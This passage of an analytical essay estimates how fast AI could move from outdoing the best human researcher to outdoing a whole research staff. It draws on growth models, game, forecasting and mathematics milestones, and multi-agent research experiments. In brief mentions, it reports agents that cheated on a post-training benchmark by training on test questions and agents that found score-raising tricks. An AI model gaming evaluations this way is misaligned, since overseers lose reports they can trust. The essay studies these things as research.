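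The effect of lowering λ to 1 depends on whether β or r is held fixed. If β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.99, so each doubling takes slightly longer than the last and progress never becomes ten times faster. If r stays at its estimated value of 1.39, β has to fall to 0.72, and progress becomes ten times faster after 23 months. This case agrees with Eth and Davidson's rule, which leaves out the parallel penalty. With the same r and a λ of 0.5, reaching the tenfold pace takes 44 months and requires software to improve about 15-million-fold. It is unclear whether software can improve that much on fixed hardware.

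A slower starting rate would also lengthen the calculated time. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that software improvements alone reduce running costs by a factor of 3.22 a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every seven months, and the calculated time rises from 17 months to 27. The table adds two possible intervals to each case, counting from the individual threshold.

| Assumptions | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months from collective threshold to tenfold pace | Total with a 2-month interval | Total with a 24-month interval |
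|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ 1.40, β 1.01 (Chan and colleagues) | 76% | 17 | 19 | 41 |
| The same, with a first doubling of 7 months | 76% | 27 | 29 | 51 |
| λ 1, β 0.72 | 82% | 23 | 25 | 47 |
| λ 0.5, β 0.36 | 91% | 44 | 46 | 68 |
| λ 1, β 1.01 | 101% | Never | Never | Never |

On the central estimates, an interval of two months is about a tenth of the time from the individual threshold to the tenfold pace, and it matters much less than the uncertainty about λ alone. An interval of 24 months is almost three fifths of the total. During it, a system better than any human researcher would exist while AI improved at roughly its present pace. At 4.5 months per doubling, software would still improve about fortyfold in that time. But a government that noticed the first superhuman designer would have two years before the acceleration described by Chan and colleagues began, and another 17 months before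 it reached its tenfold mark.

None of these cases accounts for shortages of chips or data, which Chan and colleagues leave out for simplicity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which more thinking only partly makes up for a shortage of computing power, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as today. Progress could still reach ten times today's pace, but the acceleration would weaken on the way there.

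### Why a loop with fixed rounds never reaches infinity

In the equation behind the 17 months, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take only about 19 months altogether. Software quality would therefore become infinite two months after progress reached ten times today's pace.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this can't happen, and Ord shows that the model predicts it because the equation treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately speeding up the search for the next one. Real improvement happens in rounds, each lasting one generation time, because a successor can't start work until the developer has trained and tested it.

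If each round takes three months and adds the square of the system's current ability, an ability of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year, and to more than three million in the following round. Ability eventually overtakes any quantity that grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. It is still finite at any given date, because the loop has completed a limited number of rounds, each of which added a limited amount.

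Ability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a limited time. If the first round takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into six months. If instead the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time grows without limit and ability never reaches infinity. Ord proves that adding the same small amount of ability in every round is enough to reach infinity if the rounds shrink fast enough, and that no gain is large enough if they don't.

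He considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting its surrounding software, but they improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He therefore expects growth to accelerate while rounds get shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and eventually plateau. This doesn't reassure him, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

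Rounds also change the 17-month estimate. By the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality doubles in about two weeks, while large training runs take three months or more. A developer can train a model that is several doublings better than the last one, so this isn't a contradiction, but the copies can't use those gains until the new model is ready. Suppose they switch to better software only every three months. With the same λ, β and starting growth rate, which is about 13.5 per cent a month, software quality after each round is roughly

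new quality = old quality × (1 + 0.405 × old quality^0.39)

The software level starts at 1 and rises over nine rounds to 1.4, 2.1, 3.2, 5.2, 9.1, 18, 40, 109 and 383. The pace of progress reaches tenfold after the ninth round, at 27 months, which is ten months later than in the continuous version. Software improves fivefold in the next round and keeps accelerating, but its level never becomes infinite.

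Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a related limit using a reproduction number, an idea borrowed from the study of epidemics. The number compares how much a gain in research ability increases further research with how much harder the next gain becomes. When it is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. It equals r if all software gains feed into the research workforce, as in Chan and colleagues' equation.

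Burtsev shows that a small lead, measured in doublings of ability, can grow by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number during each delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to, however much research the company does. With a reproduction number of 1.39, a lead could grow at most 3.7-fold in a year if the delay is three months, and 1.9-fold if it is six months. This limit applies only while the reproduction number and the delay stay roughly constant. Burtsev also shows that a loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may look like ordinary fast progress at first, so a company might not notice when its research became self-amplifying.

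### A lower bound on the interval

If a developer can't reach the collective threshold by running more copies of its current model, it needs at least one new model generation, so the interval is at least as long as the time it takes to develop one.

Let F be the shortfall, the factor by which the first superhuman designers together fall short of the human researchers. Let G be the factor by which each new generation raises their combined output, and T the generation time. The number of generations needed is

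n = log F / log G, rounded up to a whole number

and the interval is at least n × T.

In an earlier example, a very expensive first designer left its developer with 200 copies to match a staff of 2,000, so F is 10. If each generation triples the copies' output, the developer needs three generations. Training alone takes three months per generation, so the interval is at least nine months. A single generation that raised output tenfold would cut this to three months, the minimum, since the developer needs at least one generation. Designing the training run and testing the result would add to these figures, unless the copies did both very quickly.

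The bound assumes that work on the next model starts when the individual threshold is crossed. If a developer is already training a successor by then, it has to wait only for the rest of that run. But the first superhuman designer would have contributed little or nothing to that successor. If closing the gap depends on the designer's own ideas, the developer has to wait for a full generation.

Shorter training rounds also lower the bound. Eth and Davidson suggest that a developer could use some of each gain in training efficiency to train faster. If algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, the developer could make the next model ten times larger and still train it in a third of the time. They also expect an accelerating company to value finishing early much more than companies do now. If three generations took three months, one and a half months and three weeks, the interval would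 be a little over five months instead of nine. The first round would still take the full three months, unless the efficiency gains came before it started.

Because so much depends on generation times, Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report them, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. Without those reports, outsiders can estimate the length of the training run but not of the whole loop.

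### The interval and the lead over rivals

A leading company's rivals will have their own superhuman designers before its AI systems collectively outdo the human researchers if the interval between the two stages is longer than the company's lead. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The leading company's nearest rivals are probably closer than that.

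If the interval is two months, a company with a four-month lead crosses both thresholds before its rival crosses the first. At today's pace, a four-month lead means software a little less than twice as good. On the central estimates of λ and β, by the time the leader reached the tenfold pace, its software would be about 18 times as good as that of a rival following the same path four months later. Ord gives this widening gap as one reason to worry about recursive self-improvement, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

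If the interval were 24 months, the same rival would have its own superhuman designer for 20 months before the leader's copies collectively outperformed the human researchers. Several companies would then be running a few expensive copies each.

Burtsev's model suggests that such a group can accelerate even when none of its members could do so alone. In one of his scenarios, three developers each have a reproduction number below 1, but they pick up enough of one another's improvements to put the group above 1. They go from human-level AI to far beyond it in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that are more secretive take 6.1 years, although they do a quarter more research. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from data, so the durations aren't forecasts. The scenarios do show that r can be lower for a single company than for the field whose papers Ho and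 Whitfill counted. Applying the 17-month calculation to one company would require that company's r.

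## Games, forecasting and mathematics: from beating one expert to beating the group

Estimates so far of the time between the two stages range from nothing to several years, mainly because nobody knows how expensive the first superhuman designer will be. In Go, chess, forecasting and mathematics, AI has already beaten individual experts and has beaten or equalled some groups, so we have dates for both events. A match shows only that a machine had passed a threshold by that day, and it may have done so much earlier.

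### Go

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. Fourteen months later, in May 2017, it beat a team of five Chinese professionals who discussed their moves with one another.

However, the top-ranked player in 2016 was Ke Jie, not Lee, and AlphaGo clinched its match against Ke the day before the team game. If the individual threshold means beating the best player in a formal match, the interval was one day. An anonymous version had won 60 online games against leading professionals, including Ke, around New Year 2017. Nobody arranged a team game until almost five months later, and the 2016 version never played a team of five professionals.

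It is also unclear how much stronger five professionals are than one. A game of Go is a single sequence of moves, so a team can't divide it up. Its members can only catch one another's mistakes and argue about which of a few good moves is best.

The program that beat the team was a later model than the one that beat Lee. DeepMind's published ratings put it about 1,100 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player wins roughly one game in 600. It also ran on less hardware, using four of Google's AI chips in one machine instead of 48 spread over many. The improvement came from better training, not from more copies or more computing power.

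### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Two years later Kasparov beat a "world team" of more than 50,000 people in a game played over the internet. The team voted on each move, with advice from several strong young players. A machine that could beat Kasparov would probably have beaten that team too, so against human players alone, the interval in chess between beating the best player and beating a group was close to zero.

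People using computers were much harder to beat. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that also included grandmasters with computers. For years afterwards, a person who knew when to distrust a chess program could improve on its play.

There is little evidence for when human–computer teams stopped outperforming engines alone. In a 2014 tournament, teams of people and computers reportedly won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. In a similar event in 2017, an unaided engine came first and the best human–computer team came third. These were small online events, and a single result can't establish a date. Almost every game in top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, now ends in a draw, which also suggests that people no longer add much. But draws would be common anyway if engines were already close to perfect play,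 leaving little for anyone to add.

If people stopped adding anything useful between 2014 and 2017, that was 17 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. By then, the engines were newer programs running on much faster computers. The comparison matters for AI design because human researchers already work with AI tools. If the collective threshold means outdoing researchers who keep those tools, AI could reach it long after outdoing the best researcher working without them.

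### Forecasting

Forecasters can combine their judgements by averaging them, which makes it easy to compare one expert with a group. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems, known as bots, answer the same questions as a team of ten expert forecasters, known as Pros. The ten best bots also form a team. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

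score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each score into the typical shortfall in the probability the bots gave to the true outcome. The sixth comparison comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Shortfall in probability | Clear win for the Pros? |
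|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

In under a year, the bot team went from well behind the Pro team to roughly level with it. Individual bots still trail the best Pros. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. A group of AI systems has therefore drawn roughly level with a group of experts before any single system has beaten the best expert, the reverse of the order Good imagined.

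That ordering is uncertain for two reasons. With so many individuals on one leaderboard, luck can decide who comes first. The Pros could also see and discuss one another's forecasts, as Metaculus explains in its account of the spring tournament, so each Pro's score already included some of the benefit of working in a group. A Pro working alone might have been easier to beat.

Adding more bots helped only up to a point. In spring the best bot scored −4.51 alone against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 and larger teams did worse. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In a median, a poor forecaster's prediction counts as much as a good one's. A research group could ignore its weaker members' ideas, but only if it could recognise which ideas were weak.

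The bots improved mainly through newer models and better software around them. The ten highest-scoring bot makers who answered the spring survey, excluding Metaculus's own bots, all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts. The best bot that only gave a model one standard prompt fell from 2nd of 96 in mid-2025 to 18th of 173. The bot team combined different systems built by different people, so its success is not evidence about running many copies of one system.

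Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, which is a group judgement. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

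But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and newer AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. It admits that this adjustment gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the parity claim, partly because a system that follows market prices will overreact whenever the market does. It also cites the Pros' large leads on Metaculus, but the two tournaments of 2026 no longer support that argument. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

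A crowd of ordinary forecasters is easier to beat than a small team of selected Pros, but still hard to beat. The Metaculus community prediction, a median of all users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would pass the community by April 2026 and the Pros more than a year later, by mid-2027.

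In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, beating hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and adds that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

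### Mathematics

Solving an open problem in mathematics comes closer to the collective threshold, because a problem stays open only if everyone in the field has failed to solve it or never seriously tried. Two Epoch AI benchmarks separate problems a specialist can solve from problems the field has not solved.

FrontierMath Tier 4 problems are extremely hard, but the mathematicians who wrote them know the answers. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of them. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a corrected set of 43, and that Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated. An individual mathematician probably couldn't match that, because the problems come from many specialities.

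The other benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), began with 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 for their difficulty and interest. An AI system has one attempt, $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other systems solved none.

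That result is already out of date as a measure of what AI can do at any price. According to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 17 can't be compared directly with the official score of 2, because they include solutions that cost far more than $300 or had human help, and the page does not give a total for AI alone.

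An unsolved problem may also be one that hardly anyone has tried. In January, after GPT-5.2 Pro solved an Erdős problem more or less by itself, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that Erdős's problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, that many have had little attention, and that people rarely report AI's failures, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Bloom's selection deals with much of this by leaving out the easy problems, and the official run counts every failure. OpenAI's own announcements don't count every failure. It announced ten new results from Astra in August but has not disclosed how many other problems Astra had failed to solve, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out.

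Company claims about new theorems are also worth checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, when it had only found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom called the ten August 2026 results "big news", though SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that none had been peer reviewed. Lean had checked the proofs, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem.

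AI has also reportedly beaten mathematicians working alone and in pairs. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers says GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Epoch AI, quoted by Human Progress, says an AI solved a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson posed in 2019 and had since tried several times to prove without success.

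AI solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years while it still fell short of the best individuals on other work. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that in June the best AI system to take part in First Proof, a test made of previously unseen problems, scored 6 out of 10, below what top mathematicians can do.

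The most striking case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 and said he had found it with an internal version of the company's Claude model. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. If so, one mathematician and an AI proved what the whole field had failed to prove.

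Alpöge still contributed the approach. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar result and found a substitute for the step that does not carry over to whole numbers. Claude then did much of the hardest work, some of which he says he does not yet fully understand. Similarly, in human–computer chess teams, a person added something the machine lacked.

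If AI passed the individual threshold in mathematics around September 2026, when it saturated Tier 4, it was solving some of the field's hardest open problems within two months, and in at least one case earlier. Several models from two companies did this work, and the companies have not said how much computing power or how many parallel attempts they used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a better model or more copies made the difference.

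### How far the cases apply to AI design

None of these cases clearly shows a developer beating a group by running more copies of the system that had beaten an individual, partly because extra copies would have had little to do. Copies of AlphaGo can't divide a game of Go among themselves the way AI researchers can divide up experiments. The cases are therefore more informative about situations where copying is not enough and the developer has to wait for a better model.

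A better model may take longer to arrive in AI design than in games, forecasting or mathematics. Go has fixed rules, so AlphaGo could play against itself and learn from the result of each game. Developers can give a forecasting bot old data and test it on questions whose answers are already known, as often as they need to. Lean can check a proof much faster than people can, even one of 17 million lines, like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In AI research, an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large training run, which takes months and costs a great deal. Researchers also have no agreed score for a better AI system, only benchmarks that each measure part of what matters.

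The gap between the best individual and the group is also much wider in AI research. Five Go professionals may be only slightly stronger than one, and a median of many forecasts is only somewhat more accurate than the best person's. But in the invented company with 2,000 researchers, the staff does 200 times the work of its best member, because they can work on different things. A model that had only just passed the best researcher would therefore have much further to go to beat the group than AlphaGo did after beating Lee. Copies of the model could also work on different things, which would close much of that gap if the developer could afford to run them.

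Mathematics is the closest comparison to AI research, since mathematicians try many ideas in parallel and one good idea can be worth more than a great deal of routine work. Some parts of AI research can also be checked as quickly as mathematics. A company can find out in hours whether a program trains a model in half the time, but not whether a new line of research deserves a year of its chips. Its AI systems might therefore outdo its whole staff at speeding up code while its best researcher still chooses research directions better than any of the systems.

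## Experiments with AI agents working in parallel

Several groups have tested how much AI agents gain from dividing work among themselves. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or code editor.

Which experiments help estimate the time between the two stages depends on how many chips the developer can spare. If it can run only a few copies of its first superhuman designer, it has to choose between splitting its computing power among them and letting one copy think for longer. Experiments that give a team and a single agent the same total computing power help with that choice. If it can run thousands of copies, it needs to know how much more they get done than a few, which calls for experiments where total computing power grows with the number of agents.

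No experiment so far has used an agent that designs AI better than the best human researcher. Such an agent might gain more from parallel work than today's agents do, because it could give its copies clearer instructions and catch more of their mistakes. It might also gain less, if it were so good on its own that its copies rarely thought of anything it had missed.

### Splitting a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

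Each team had one of four structures. In independent teams, the agents worked alone, and the system joined their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent handed out subtasks and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated. Hybrid teams had a coordinator and also let members message each other directly. The table gives average success rates for single agents and for two of the structures.

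| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Using a command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. A single agent searched one source after another and covered too little, whereas a team could assign separate agents to the news, official filings and the company's operations. Crafting in Minecraft can't be divided this way. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the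 third did anything useful.

Averaged over all the tasks and structures, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results ranged from an 81 per cent gain to a 70 per cent loss, so the average is little help in predicting any particular case. AI research includes both kinds of work. Testing twenty settings of a training program is like the financial tasks, while finding out why a model behaves strangely is more like crafting the wall, because each test depends on the last result.

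Teams can also spread mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work failed coordination caused, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Teams failed to finish tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

The study also varied team size from one agent to nine. Teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, did best with seven agents. With the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained less and less beyond five. Communication seems to be the main cause. The number of exchanges grew with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled the exchanges. Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is spread too thin beyond three or four agents, though their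 Flash teams kept improving beyond that size.

*PACE* (2026) gives a formula for this cost. If K agents exchange messages over T rounds and share a budget of B tokens, then each time an agent acts, the number of tokens it has to think with is

(B − S) / (K × T)

where S is the total spent on instructions and on rereading earlier messages. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens and these overheads take 5,000 tokens per agent. A single agent has 95,000 tokens left for thinking. Ten agents that talk for three rounds have 50,000 between them, or about 1,700 each per round.

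Two other studies from 2026 held the budget fixed and found no advantage for teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require combining several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent got 55 per cent right and a team working in sequence got 51 per cent. With 100 tokens, the team led by 46 per cent to 33, but it wrote almost four times as many words in its visible answers, so the budgets weren't equal. Even when offered 10,000 tokens, the model used only about 1,250 by its own count, so the comparison is weak evidence about long pieces of work.

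*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) gave a single agent and a three-role team the same number of model calls. Tuning raised the single agent's score by 0.097 and the team's by 0.112, a difference well within the noise. The two still scored the same when the team had two to three times as much computing power.

While chips are scarce, then, a developer should run several copies for work that splits into independent parts and let one copy think for longer on the rest. But these tests compare results by tokens used, without measuring time, so they don't show how much parallel work could shorten the interval between the two stages. A team that only matches a single agent using the same number of tokens may still finish much sooner if its members work simultaneously.

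Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stopped helping on tasks that a single agent already completed more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this were true of AI research, the copies would add less the better the designer was. Their rule matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task on which they checked it separately. But the link between a strong single agent and smaller gains from a team was not statistically significant in their strictest analysis, which allows for their having only six kinds of task. The limit may also come from how the tasks are scored. An agent that already passes most of a pass-or-fail test leaves a team little room for improvement, whereas AI research has no maximum score.

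### Paying for more agents

Adding agents looks more useful when the budget grows with them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents to research different parts of the question at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

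Anthropic says that single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams use about fifteen times as many. On those figures, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent but did less than twice as well. Anthropic attributes much of the benefit to the extra tokens. In a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

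In the same analysis, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger performance gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget. This is one comparison on one kind of task, but it fits the view that a developer short of research capacity may get more from a better model than from twice as many copies.

In early versions of Anthropic's system, subagents often duplicated each other's work. When the lead agent gave short, vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic's engineers reduced the overlap by teaching the lead agent to define each subtask and its boundaries. Running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools at once, cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 per cent. The lead agent still had to wait for the slowest subagent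 before continuing, and Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research tasks do.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of different sizes on building web applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while the total kept rising. A team of sixteen would therefore use more than twice as many tokens as a team of eight. A developer with idle chips might accept this if the larger team finished sooner.

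### AI research with a score to beat

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, was the first widely used comparison of agents and people on AI research. It has seven research engineering problems that are scored automatically. When agents and human experts each had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. People gained more from extra time, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. METR calculated the agents' scores for longer time limits by taking the best of several shorter runs, so the result was an early sign that repeated attempts by a weak agent bring diminishing returns.

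RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest. Its problems were designed to take an expert about eight hours, and the best systems can now handle some problems that take days. Newer tests use harder tasks or give agents more time.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small model, a target test, ten hours and one H100 chip. In March 2026 the best agent scored 23.2 per cent on average, against 51.1 per cent for the versions tuned by the models' developers. Agents beat the developers' versions in some narrow cases, and some cheated by training on the test questions.

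Those scores are probably out of date. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that improved results by giving the agent's work more structure. One, DataMaster, organises alternative ways of preparing data into a tree and pools the resources it finds. *TrainExplorer* (2026) also reports benchmark results for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of this work tests whether extra copies of an agent help. With one chip for ten hours, a large team would spend most of its time waiting to run experiments, a small-scale example of the shortage of experiment compute.

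An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to the copying argument. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher's performance (a score of 0) and the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers (a score of 1).

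Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own workspace but sharing findings and code, reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which made it easier to find tricks that raised the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics dataset, they found that the most common answer to a question was often the right one, so Wen and colleagues used that dataset only to check methods found elsewhere. The best method carried over to new data in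 mathematics and coding. But another of the top methods, tested in Anthropic's production training system, gained half a point, which could have been noise.

Left to choose their own ideas, the nine agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially training the model on its own predictions. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, the team improved faster and finished with a higher score. This supports the worry that copies of one model have the same ideas, though for this problem a few different instructions were an easy remedy.

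Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their experiment can't support extrapolating to thousands of agents, because they ran nine in every condition and chose models small enough to train in under two hours. If a training run took months, adding agents would not shorten the wait for its results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a larger human comparison. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, testing methods that each took about 30 minutes to train and posting results to a shared forum. The 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight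 hours each to propose a method, and the team implemented their 30 ideas.

The human ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average. But the people had one attempt and couldn't see how their idea had scored, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The result is still an example, on a narrow job, of events happening in the opposite order to Good's. Five agents, none of them as good an AI designer as the best human, outdid a group of experienced researchers by trying far more things.

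Their agents also converged on similar methods. On flattery, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers, and on power seeking, 95 per cent used a single family of techniques. This overlap didn't seem to matter, since teams that explored more widely did no better, and giving five agents five different human ideas to start from didn't help either. The results may differ from those of the earlier experiment because the problems differ. Published research already suggests good ways to reduce flattery, so agents that all follow the literature choose sensible methods. Supervising a strong model with a weak one has no established solution, so nine agents pursuing the same idea waste most of their effort.

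When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the agents achieved 17.1 per cent of the possible improvement on flattery, down from 23.3 per cent. This suggests that the agents benefited from working as a team, but each version was run only once.

Money was no obstacle, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Eight hours of an agent's time would cost $32, only about three times the $10 per researcher-day calculated earlier from GPT-6 Sol's prices.

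One part of the study resembles a step of recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on a test of good behaviour, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. Sonnet 5 could only choose the data, and the gains were in behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether it could have made its successor more capable.

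Neither study compared teams of different sizes, so neither shows how much adding agents speeds up research, and the parallel penalty for AI researchers remains unmeasured. Timing teams of one, three, nine and twenty-seven agents on the same problem would be a first step toward measuring it.

### AI research without a score

In all of these tests, the agents are told what to improve and get a score for how well they are doing. Much of AI research has no such score, and someone has to decide which question is worth asking and whether the evidence answers it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of research by giving them the central question of a research paper that was not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

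They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives differs from the expected data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. It could also start subagents.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven researchers who made predictions beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But both sets of authors rejected the resulting papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

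Both agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. Running more copies would have added computing power, but these agents were already leaving most of their budget unused.

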